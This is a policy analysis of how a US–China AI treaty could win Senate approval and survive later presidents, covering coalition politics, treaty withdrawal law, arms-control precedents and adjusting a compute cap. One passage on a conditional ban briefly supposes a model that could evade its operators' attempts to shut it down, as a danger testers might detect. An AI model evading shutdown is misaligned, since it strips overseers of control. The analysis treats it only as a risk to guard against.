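Two of the signers will matter more in January. Van Hollen is a contender for majority leader, a post with great influence over what reaches the floor. Maria Cantwell of Washington is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, so she is in line to replace Cruz as chair. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, her staff presented the letter as a call for a "formal agreement."

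The House letter on AI diplomacy with China asked for less: shared safety standards and "red lines," a crisis channel, talks between researchers, and work to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to others (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). A week later, the US and China agreed on the channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Another House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, circulated a broader letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026).

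In the Senate Commerce talks, negotiators struggled to agree even on domestic AI rules. They discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters (2026), in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

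### Where the main groups stood on an international agreement

Few of the groups that could influence a vote had taken a position on a binding treaty by December 2026, so their views have to be inferred from their statements on related questions.

**The White House** accepted talks but not limits on AI development. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting in November that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. These statements suggest the administration might agree to restrict particular uses of AI, such as launching an attack without a human decision, but not the training of better models.

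Congressional leaders focused on domestic rules and competition with China. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down by themselves and that a moratorium on development would mean losing "our edge to China." Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on the bill with Amy Klobuchar, but his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries pointed to Lori Trahan's work on the Frontier Act, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer pressed Trump to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

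**China hawks** belong to both parties, as the Coons–Cotton resolution on American dominance showed. Before the September summit, lawmakers urged Trump to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026). IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) later reported that senators were sharply divided over Trump's dealings with Xi, including on AI.

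A politician can want both to keep chips from China and to reach an agreement with it. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter the same day she joined Schumer at a news conference on the summit, where Democrats were pressing Trump over export controls (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). But Warren is a Democrat who already favors strict rules, and no Republican hawk had taken both positions so publicly.

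**The populist right** distrusts AI companies about as much as the left does. Besides his testing bill, Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk," according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). In September, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. But Hawley also introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off AI trade and joint research with China. A politician with that record could support strict limits on OpenAI and still vote against any treaty that gave China a say in them.

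**The progressive left** was the most willing to accept a halt. The bill from Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Basu reports that it would also pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Casar also signed the House letter on talks with China. This group might find a modest treaty too weak to support.

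**Centrist Democrats** disagreed with one another. Popli reported that Elissa Slotkin's plan would pause the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. The plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). The United States could take all these measures alone. Slotkin wrote in her announcement, *Now is the moment for action* (2026), that the government "needs to get its house in order." The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, was more willing to involve Beijing. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to explore a slower pace together. Chris Coons and Sam Liccardo, by contrast, had stressed staying ahead of China.

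**National-security veterans** had no common position, but some well-known ones favored slowing down. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee and the Republican nominee for a Michigan Senate seat in 2026, said Amodei's September essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Neither statement endorsed a treaty, but Rogers's is better evidence of what Republicans can say, because he made it as a Trump ally running in a swing state.

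**Religious bodies** include the Catholic Church, which came closest of these groups to endorsing such a treaty. In December 2023 Pope Francis called for "a binding international treaty" on how countries develop and use AI. In 2025 a group of American evangelical leaders wrote to Trump in favor of developing AI tools but warned against machines that nobody could control. Evangelicals vote heavily Republican, so their pastors could reach senators who would ignore a letter from Democrats. However, the evangelical leaders' letter asked for wise leadership and contained no plan for dealing with China.

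**Unions** have mostly treated AI as a tool that employers use. The Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because those laws can protect workers. A treaty on training runs would not directly limit how an employer uses an existing model to monitor or replace staff. Construction unions also get work from building data centers, so a cap might divide the labor movement.

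### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people can pass a law protecting an endangered species even if some support it because they think nature has rights, others because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others because it might yield a medicine.

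Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. At the time, researchers who worried about present harms, such as biased software, often treated those who worried about much more powerful future systems as rivals for attention. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could cooperate on specific policies that served both while still disagreeing about which problem mattered more.

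The statement that Mullen and Rice signed worked this way. Bannon also signed it, as did Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Vatican on AI. Its text was only a sentence or two long, so signers did not have to accept each other's arguments. Senators have the same freedom, since a resolution of ratification need not explain why they support a treaty.

A coalition's agreement can fail if its members have agreed only on a word. CBS News reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." When Sanders talks about banning superintelligence, he means something far more dangerous than a chatbot. Trump and Sanders could both welcome "an agreement on super intelligence" while expecting opposite things from it. A coalition would discover the disagreement when it had to draft a definition.

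Such a coalition can also fail later, when circumstances change and its members' different reasons for joining start to matter. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and a new method makes each operation three times as productive. Keeping models no more capable than before would require lowering the cap to about 3 × 10²³. Members who fear losing control of AI would insist on that. Members who joined to slow the building of data centers would see no need, since the number of data centers had not changed, and hawks would first want to know whether China had the method too. The coalition would have to strike a new bargain, though its members had never agreed on the treaty's purpose. This problem is more serious for an AI treaty than for a nuclear test ban, which does not need adjusting every year.

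### Trading across issues

Groups that cannot agree on one measure can trade support on two, so that each group gets something it wants. Unlike a side deal with a single senator, this trade becomes part of the treaty text.

The main trade in AI policy has been federal safety rules in return for overriding state laws. Companies dislike following many different state laws, and safety advocates want binding federal rules. The Frontier Act would address both concerns by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks and barring states from regulating AI development for three years.

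Suppose a package combines safety requirements with the loss of state AI laws. Supporters of federal rules value the two parts at 3 and −2, while members close to industry value them at −1 and 2. Each group would reject the part it dislikes on its own but gains 1 from the package. A third group, from states with strong AI laws, values the parts at 2 and −4, so it loses 2 and votes no. A trade fails when it drives away more members than it brings in.

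Something like this has happened twice. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise collapsed when people who wanted to protect children and artists told Blackburn that its exemptions were too weak. In 2026 the Frontier Act lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats because it would override state laws. Cantwell, who was not part of the Senate talks, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. If she becomes chair of the Commerce Committee, a trade that worked for Cruz may have to change.

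The obvious trade for a treaty would combine Schumer's demand for tighter chip controls with Van Hollen's request for an agreement. Hawks would get a way to slow China regardless of what it signed, and supporters of diplomacy would get negotiations. Warren's position shows that both aims can appeal to the same person. But China would not be party to the Senate's bargain and could refuse to negotiate while the controls tightened. That would give hawks what they wanted and leave supporters of an agreement with nothing. The trade would be safer if some controls took effect only after talks had begun or failed.

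### Starting with small measures

A coalition can also begin with something most groups accept and add stronger measures later. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then agreed three years later to end it. By then companies were closer to having substitutes, and the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was stronger.

This approach has three weaknesses:

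1. **A small success can satisfy the public.** The 1963 test ban removed the fallout, and with it much of the pressure for a complete ban.
2. **Opponents can see what comes next.** A senator might value a reporting rule at 2 but see a 40 percent chance that it leads to a cap, which the senator values at −6. The rule is then worth 2 − 2.4, or −0.4, and the senator votes against a measure that looks harmless.
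3. **Each step takes time.** If Congress needs two years for each of three steps, the cap arrives in six. With algorithms improving threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would by then take about 1.4 × 10²⁴. A cap that would comfortably prevent such a model now would barely do so.

Supporters can reduce the second problem by requiring a separate vote before any cap. If that lowered the senator's estimate from 40 to 30 percent, the reporting rule would be worth 0.2 and the senator would vote yes. But the requirement would make the rule less attractive to people who support it because it might lead to a cap, and it would do nothing about the lost time.

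### From a reporting rule to a cap: a worked example

A treaty clause could require developers to notify their government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order used that threshold, and so does the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It is high enough to spare small companies, which have defenders in Congress. In September, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, according to Solender.

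The clause could grow in two stages, with governments first exchanging the reports and later forbidding the runs. The table gives each group's likely response, inferred from the statements and bills described above because almost nobody has taken a public position on this exact clause.

| Group | Report to the US government | Exchange reports with China | Ban runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
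| White House | No, if a law requires it | Perhaps, through the incident channel | No |
| Republican leaders | Perhaps, if the law overrides state rules | Doubtful | No |
| China hawks | Yes, to learn what needs protecting from spies | Only if inspectors can check China's reports | Mostly no |
| Populist right | Yes, to control large companies | Doubtful | Divided |
| Progressive left | Yes, as a minimum | Yes | Yes |
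| Centrist Democrats | Yes | Mostly yes | Divided |
| Security veterans | Yes, for early warning | Mostly yes, to avoid miscalculation | Divided |
| Religious bodies | Yes, to keep humans in control | Probably | Perhaps |
| Unions | Yes, if state worker protections survive | Little interest | Divided |

Reporting to Washington appeals to nearly everyone because it serves many purposes. Hawley could say it would "put a little more process around" the administration's informal testing, as he said of his own bill. Klobuchar could call it basic safety, and a hawk could call it counterintelligence. But a statute would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

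Exchanging reports with China would drive many Republicans out of the coalition. A report on a planned training run would show a rival how far ahead an American company was and when its next model might appear. Hawks would want to see China's reports first, and would doubt them. Hawley might leave too, given his bill to cut ties with China. The White House could in principle accept this stage more easily than the domestic rule, because the government can share reports it already holds without a new law. But it would have few to share if reporting were voluntary.

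When the clause becomes a ban, it also starts to lose Democrats. Those who supported reporting as a way to keep the United States safely ahead would have to vote to hold American companies back. Unions would have to weigh their distrust of AI companies against construction jobs. The remaining supporters would include Sanders and his allies, perhaps some religious leaders, and any populists who fear AI more than they distrust China.

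As a hypothetical example, suppose all 56 members of the Democratic caucus in the new Senate and 20 Republicans support domestic reporting, for a total of 76. If adding an exchange of reports with China loses 10 of those Republicans and 2 Democrats, 64 senators remain, which is too few for a treaty but enough to end a filibuster and pass a law. If adding the ban loses 6 more Republicans and 14 more Democrats, only 44 remain, too few for any route through Congress. On these numbers, supporters should put the exchange of reports in ordinary legislation, because it would fail as a treaty.

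A conditional ban might keep more of these groups in the coalition. Governments could exchange reports from the start and forbid larger training runs only if testers in both countries found a specified danger, such as a model that could evade its operators' attempts to shut it down. Centrists could support that as insurance, and progressives as a way to get a ban eventually. Hawks would have more reason to stay if American testers had to agree before the ban took effect. The groups would then disagree about the test, including how dangerous a model has to be and who decides. Senators would vote for the treaty with different expectations about whether the ban would ever be invoked, and how soon.

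## Keeping an agreement in force after power changes hands

Most senators who vote for a treaty will have left office long before anyone knows whether it lasted. The halt in the MIRI draft could also outlast several presidents. Durability means an agreement's ability to stay in force, and be obeyed, after its authors leave office. An agreement can end in four ways:

1. A government withdraws, usually after giving the notice that the text requires.
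2. The agreement reaches its expiry date and the parties do not renew it.
3. A government stops paying for the agreement, or repeals or ignores the law that carries it out.
4. Another party violates the agreement and the rest stop complying.

Congress can override the agreement in domestic law while it is still formally in force. If a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute. Congress could therefore legalize a training run that the United States was still obligated to China to ban.

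### Who can take the United States out

The Constitution sets out how the president and the Senate make a treaty but not how the country leaves one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice has changed. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. For most of the next century, presidents left treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899 President William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own, and during the twentieth century it became the norm for presidents to act alone.

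The Supreme Court has taken up the question only once. In December 1978, President Carter announced that he would end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan as part of opening relations with Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called withdrawal a political question for Congress and the president to settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit premature because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter, but wrote that if it had, the Court would have had a duty to decide. Only Justice William Brennan addressed whether Carter had the power to withdraw. He sided with Carter because of the president's power to recognize foreign governments,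 and that power would have little to do with an AI treaty.

Most legal scholars think a president may withdraw from a treaty without approval from Congress if international law allows it and Congress has not forbidden it, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. His "mirror image rule" would require approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty, but no court has adopted it.

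In 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went much further in the president's favor, concluding that Congress cannot restrict withdrawal from a treaty at all. The dispute concerned the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House had wanted to forbid the Pentagon from spending money on withdrawal but settled for a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress. President Trump withdrew without giving the notice, and the office found the law unconstitutional on that ground. Its opinions do not bind courts, but executive agencies usually follow them.

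An AI agreement approved as ordinary legislation, known as a congressional-executive agreement, might be a little better protected from presidential withdrawal. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarizes a July meeting of lawyers and congressional staff, some of whom argued that a president who cannot repeal a statute cannot cancel such an agreement either. They also cited *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a recent tariff case in which the Supreme Court recognized an exclusive power of Congress. But the Office of Legal Counsel had claimed broad presidential authority to leave NAFTA, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) still describes a legal debate over whether a president can leave trade agreements without Congress.

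### How four agreements ended

The table compares four agreements that ended between 2002 and 2026. A party handover means a change in which party holds the White House.

| Agreement | Senate vote for approval | In force | Party handovers it outlasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | 3 | American withdrawal |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | 3 | American withdrawal after a Russian violation |
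| Iran nuclear deal | None | 2016–2018, for the United States | 0 | American withdrawal |
| New START | 71–26 | 2011–2026 | 2 | Expiry |

The ABM Treaty strictly limited defenses against long-range missiles. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the US would withdraw, saying the treaty hindered US defense against missiles from terrorists and hostile states. Republicans had long wanted a national missile defense, while many Democrats preferred to keep the treaty. Just before the September 11 attacks, Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to restrict tests that would violate the treaty, but they dropped the restriction after the attacks.

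Congress took no formal action against Bush. Representative Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, and other House members sued, and a judge dismissed the case as a political question. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which had never taken effect.

Trump announced in October 2018 that he would pull the United States out of the INF Treaty. His administration blamed Russia's banned missile and also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Republicans mostly supported him. Many Democrats agreed that Russia had cheated but thought that leaving would free Russia to build more. Congress had already paid for research on an American missile of the banned range. After the withdrawal, Congress barred the Pentagon from buying or deploying such missiles for a year but let development continue.

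The Iran deal, a political commitment that the United States, Iran and five other powers reached in 2015, limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Every Republican senator and four Democrats opposed it, but their 58 votes fell short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and pass a resolution of disapproval. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen."

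In October 2017, Trump refused to certify the Iran nuclear deal to Congress, which gave legislators 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast-track procedure. They let the deadline pass, leaving the decision to him, and he withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He complained that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

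New START had an expiry date, so it could end without either country withdrawing. In February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for the five years its text allowed, which required no new Senate vote. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), Putin offered in September 2025 to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended, and Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied.

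In January, Trump told the New York Times about the New START treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). After it expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). An American official also complained that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions calling for talks on a successor treaty and no increase in deployed weapons. Republicans mostly accepted the treaty's end. Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said negotiators had written it in "a bygone era," according to Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026). Two Senate committees held hearings, but Congress could not have renewed the treaty by itself.

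Trump promised a better treaty that would last. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it also set no timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may leave a little room for negotiation. Letting a treaty lapse in the hope of a better one has so far left the United States and Russia with no binding limits.

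In three of the four cases, American officials complained that the agreement did not cover certain countries. These were smaller hostile states for the ABM Treaty, and mainly China for the INF Treaty and New START. An AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same complaint if a third country began to catch up.

### What Senate approval was worth

The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by lopsided votes, but later presidents withdrew from both. Those presidents were Republicans, as were the ones who had negotiated the treaties, so a party may not feel bound even by its own treaties. Only six of the senators in office when the Senate approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 were still there when George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal.

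The treaties the Senate approved lasted much longer than the Iran deal. But presidents tend to submit agreements that already have broad support, and that support may have protected the treaties more than the vote did. The Iran deal might have ended just as quickly even if Obama had won 67 votes for it.

The record in the earlier table of arms votes since 1963 is more encouraging. The Senate approved fourteen of the agreements listed there, and the United States has withdrawn from only two of them. Of the other twelve, six remain in force, four expired or were replaced by later agreements, START II never took effect, and the United States suspended the CFE Treaty in 2023 after Russia left it. The United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which the table does not include.

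The six agreements still in force restrict nuclear tests, weapons in orbit, the spread of nuclear weapons, and chemical weapons. None caps the number of American long-range missiles or warheads, and every agreement that did has ended or never took effect. Those still in force mostly forbid things the United States had little interest in doing, whereas a cap on AI training would restrict an industry it wants to lead. In that respect, an AI treaty would be more like New START than the Outer Space Treaty.

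On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The list ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the main UN climate treaty. The only reason given in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), is that membership was "contrary to the interests of the United States." For UN bodies, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) observed that the order's practical effect was hard to measure because the administration had already pulled back from some of the bodies.

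The climate treaty is a good test of whether Senate approval keeps the United States in an agreement. The Senate consented to it unanimously in 1992, and Congress kept funding related programs. Yet the United States will be the first country to leave the treaty when its exit takes effect, which should happen in 2027 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). US membership has been less stable in the Paris Agreement, which was made under the same treaty but never submitted to the Senate. Obama joined it, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

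During Trump's first term, the United States left the agreement that lacked Senate approval and stayed in the older treaty, which had it. That fits the idea that approval helps, but the older treaty also required far less of the United States, and approval did not protect it in Trump's second term.

Senate approval may also make it easier to rejoin a treaty after a president withdraws. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 consent to the climate treaty still stands, so a later president could rejoin without another vote and the US would become a party again after 90 days. Nobody has tested this in court. Being able to rejoin would help less with an AI treaty, because China might refuse to revive the agreement, and companies could have trained much larger models while the US was out.

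### The law against leaving NATO

Congress made its strongest attempt to protect a treaty in December 2023. A provision sponsored by Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. It also bars spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. No earlier law had prohibited a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

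The law's constitutionality is uncertain. The 2020 opinion is still in effect, so government lawyers could argue that Congress had intruded on an exclusive presidential power. Most of the lawyers at the Brookings meeting thought the law would strengthen a court challenge to a withdrawal. Courts view presidential power as weakest when a president defies a statute, and the Biden administration did not object to this one when it became law. In a 2012 case about passports, the Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether a statute unconstitutionally limited the president's foreign policy powers, which makes a dismissal like the one in *Goldwater* less likely.

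Finding someone entitled to sue may be harder. A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury, and individual legislators usually cannot sue over harm to Congress as a whole. The possible plaintiffs identified at the Brookings meeting were defense contractors, Americans employed by NATO, and the state of Virginia, where a university and a city have NATO contracts. An early version of the law included a procedure for either chamber to authorize a lawsuit, but negotiators removed it to save the rest of the law.

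A similar law for an AI treaty would make withdrawal much harder politically if a president obeyed it. An act permitting withdrawal would usually need 60 senators to end debate, so 41 could keep the United States in the treaty. Either party would have that many members in the Senate that convenes in January 2027. Companies that made monitoring equipment or Americans who worked for the inspection body might be able to sue to challenge a withdrawal that broke the law. To avoid the problem with the NATO law, Congress could authorize each chamber in advance to sue.

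Even if a court kept the United States in a treaty, the president could still carry it out badly. European governments worry less about a formal exit from NATO than about a president who withholds appointments and blocks decisions. An AI treaty would contain more specific duties than the NATO treaty does, such as admitting inspectors, so a judge would have more to enforce. But a president could leave inspection jobs vacant, ignore intelligence about cheating, or veto every proposal in the governing council.

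### Laws, agencies and groups with something to lose

An implementing law could keep the limits in force in the United States even after the treaty ended. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaving NATO would not repeal the many statutes that refer to it, because only Congress can repeal a statute. If Congress had banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it would still be illegal for the Texas company in the earlier example to train its model after a president withdrew from the treaty.

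Hawks would object that a ban outlasting the treaty would restrict American companies but not China. They would probably insist that the ban end with the treaty. Congress could compromise by keeping the ban for a year after withdrawal. That would give legislators time to choose between repeal and a new agreement, and would reduce a president's incentive to withdraw to please the industry.

Presidents can also decline to enforce a law. In 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce a statute banning the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and American companies kept distributing it. The government usually has five years to bring federal criminal charges, so the next administration could prosecute an AI company that had relied on a similar order, but that would be too late to stop the company from training a dangerous model.

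A permanent agency would keep records of chips, train inspectors and give Congress expert testimony on compliance. But agencies are not very secure. The arms control agency was purged and later abolished. Charging data centers for inspections could make an AI agency less dependent on yearly appropriations, although Congress could still abolish it.

The Montreal Protocol suggests that a treaty is better protected when companies have a financial stake in it. Once companies had invested in substitutes for CFCs, they had a financial reason to keep the rules in place. An AI treaty could similarly benefit companies that sell monitoring equipment, conduct audits or build products on permitted models. But the largest developers might gain more from ending the cap, and they would probably lobby harder as their existing models lost value.

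Concessions that help a treaty pass can create opponents later. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on the ABM Treaty, describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy accepted tight limits because Congress would not pay for a large missile defense, but insisted on keeping the right to research and test such systems. That work sustained a program whose supporters later wanted to end the treaty. An AI treaty that let companies or the armed forces prepare for a quick return to large training runs could create opponents in the same way.

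### Exit clauses and fixed terms

The ABM Treaty also shows how an easy exit can win support. Its withdrawal clause let either country leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet negotiators and American supporters of permanent limits thought the clause unnecessary, but officials in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on it because they regarded the treaty as temporary. The clause therefore allowed people who expected the treaty to last forever and people who planned to replace it to support the same text. Bush used the clause 29 years later.

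A clause that makes exit easier is worth adding only if it raises the chance of approval enough to make up for the treaty's shorter life. Suppose a strict AI treaty has a 20 percent chance of approval and would last 15 years on average if approved, for an expected 3 years in force. If an easier exit cut the average to 6 years, the chance of approval would have to exceed 50 percent to improve on that. This comparison values every year equally, but a treaty that collapsed into an AI race might leave the world worse off than a weaker agreement that lasted.

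Agreements vary widely in how long they last and how much notice they require:

| Agreement or proposal | Term | Notice required to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| ABM and INF treaties | Unlimited | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 5 years, renewed automatically | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
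| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with an extension of 2 | 4 months |

Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. A country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to compete, and members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center had taken about four months. Most of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau (2010) studied required longer notice, and Finke calculates that four months falls at the 28th percentile. Finke also cites their argument that a right to leave encourages governments to join.

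Four months' notice would be harder on the other country. If the United States gave notice, China would have just enough time to build a data center at record speed, but the fastest gigawatt-scale site in company plans would take a year. Both countries would therefore want to keep spare capacity ready throughout the treaty. Short notice would also leave courts little time to hear a challenge to the withdrawal. The Brookings participants thought such a challenge would best proceed after a president gave notice but before the exit took effect. A rule like NATO's, which requires a president to warn Congress 180 days before giving notice, would extend the total to about ten months, but the Open Skies case suggests that a president might ignore it.

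Governments could still withdraw in some circumstances from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, allows a government to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members in AI could count as such a change. A withdrawal clause would at least specify how much notice the other members get.

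A required delay before withdrawal can help an agreement survive a hostile president. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, but members could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year to leave. The United States therefore remained a member until the day after the 2020 election, and Biden rejoined within months. The delay preserved only membership, since Trump's administration stopped carrying out the agreement's goals long before the exit.

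Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would end after five years. Before then, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end. This schedule would reassure senators who fear a permanent halt and force governments to review the evidence.

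But with an end date, everyone also knows when a race can begin. The naval limits that began with the Washington treaties expired on December 31, 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day. Finke warns that AI developers who expected a treaty to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and that companies could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

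Whether a treaty lasts depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. New START ended because Trump did nothing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty renews itself every five years unless a party gives notice, so a president who wanted to end it would have to do so openly and take the blame. Automatic renewal would keep an AI treaty from lapsing through indifference or because a divided government could not agree on a replacement. A senator who wanted an expiry date would object, but might accept automatic renewal if the treaty allowed an exit at each review.

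### A computing cap that has to change

A fixed training cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve, a problem few arms treaties have. The table shows how far a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to keep new models no more capable than at the start. One case uses the MIRI draft's estimate that efficiency triples each year, and the other assumes that restrictions on research hold growth to 30 percent a year.

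| Years in force | Cap needed if efficiency triples each year | Cap needed if efficiency grows 30 percent a year | What an unchanged cap would allow if efficiency triples, in FLOP at the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a cap lowered to keep pace would fall below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. By year five, a single H100 could exceed the cap in about seven weeks, and no inspectorate could watch every chip. Lowering the cap could therefore work for only a few years unless research restrictions slowed the efficiency gains. If they held those gains to 30 percent a year, sixteen H100s would still need more than six months to exceed the cap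 in year five.

The treaty would also need a rule for who can change the cap. Under the MIRI draft, the council could lower it by consensus. If the United States or China refused, the cap would stay the same and become less effective over time. A president who disliked the treaty could therefore weaken it by blocking every adjustment, without giving notice of withdrawal.

The treaty could instead lower the cap by a set factor each year unless the parties agreed to change it. Senators would then know the schedule when they voted. But negotiators might choose the wrong rate, and the error would compound. If the cap fell threefold each year while efficiency only doubled, the cap would be more than seven times too strict after five years. An annual technical review could correct the rate within limits the treaty sets.

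The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without each country ratifying the change, but adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which is why the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment. In the Clean Air Act, Congress also required American rules to speed up if the international schedule did. An AI law would need a similar provision, because in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat a later decision by the protocol's members as binding American law.

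Senators would probably disagree about which changes should need another vote. Those most worried about superintelligence would want the cap to be easy to lower and hard to raise, and industry's supporters would want the reverse. A compromise could let officials adjust the cap by the published formula but require Congress to approve any larger change, up or down.

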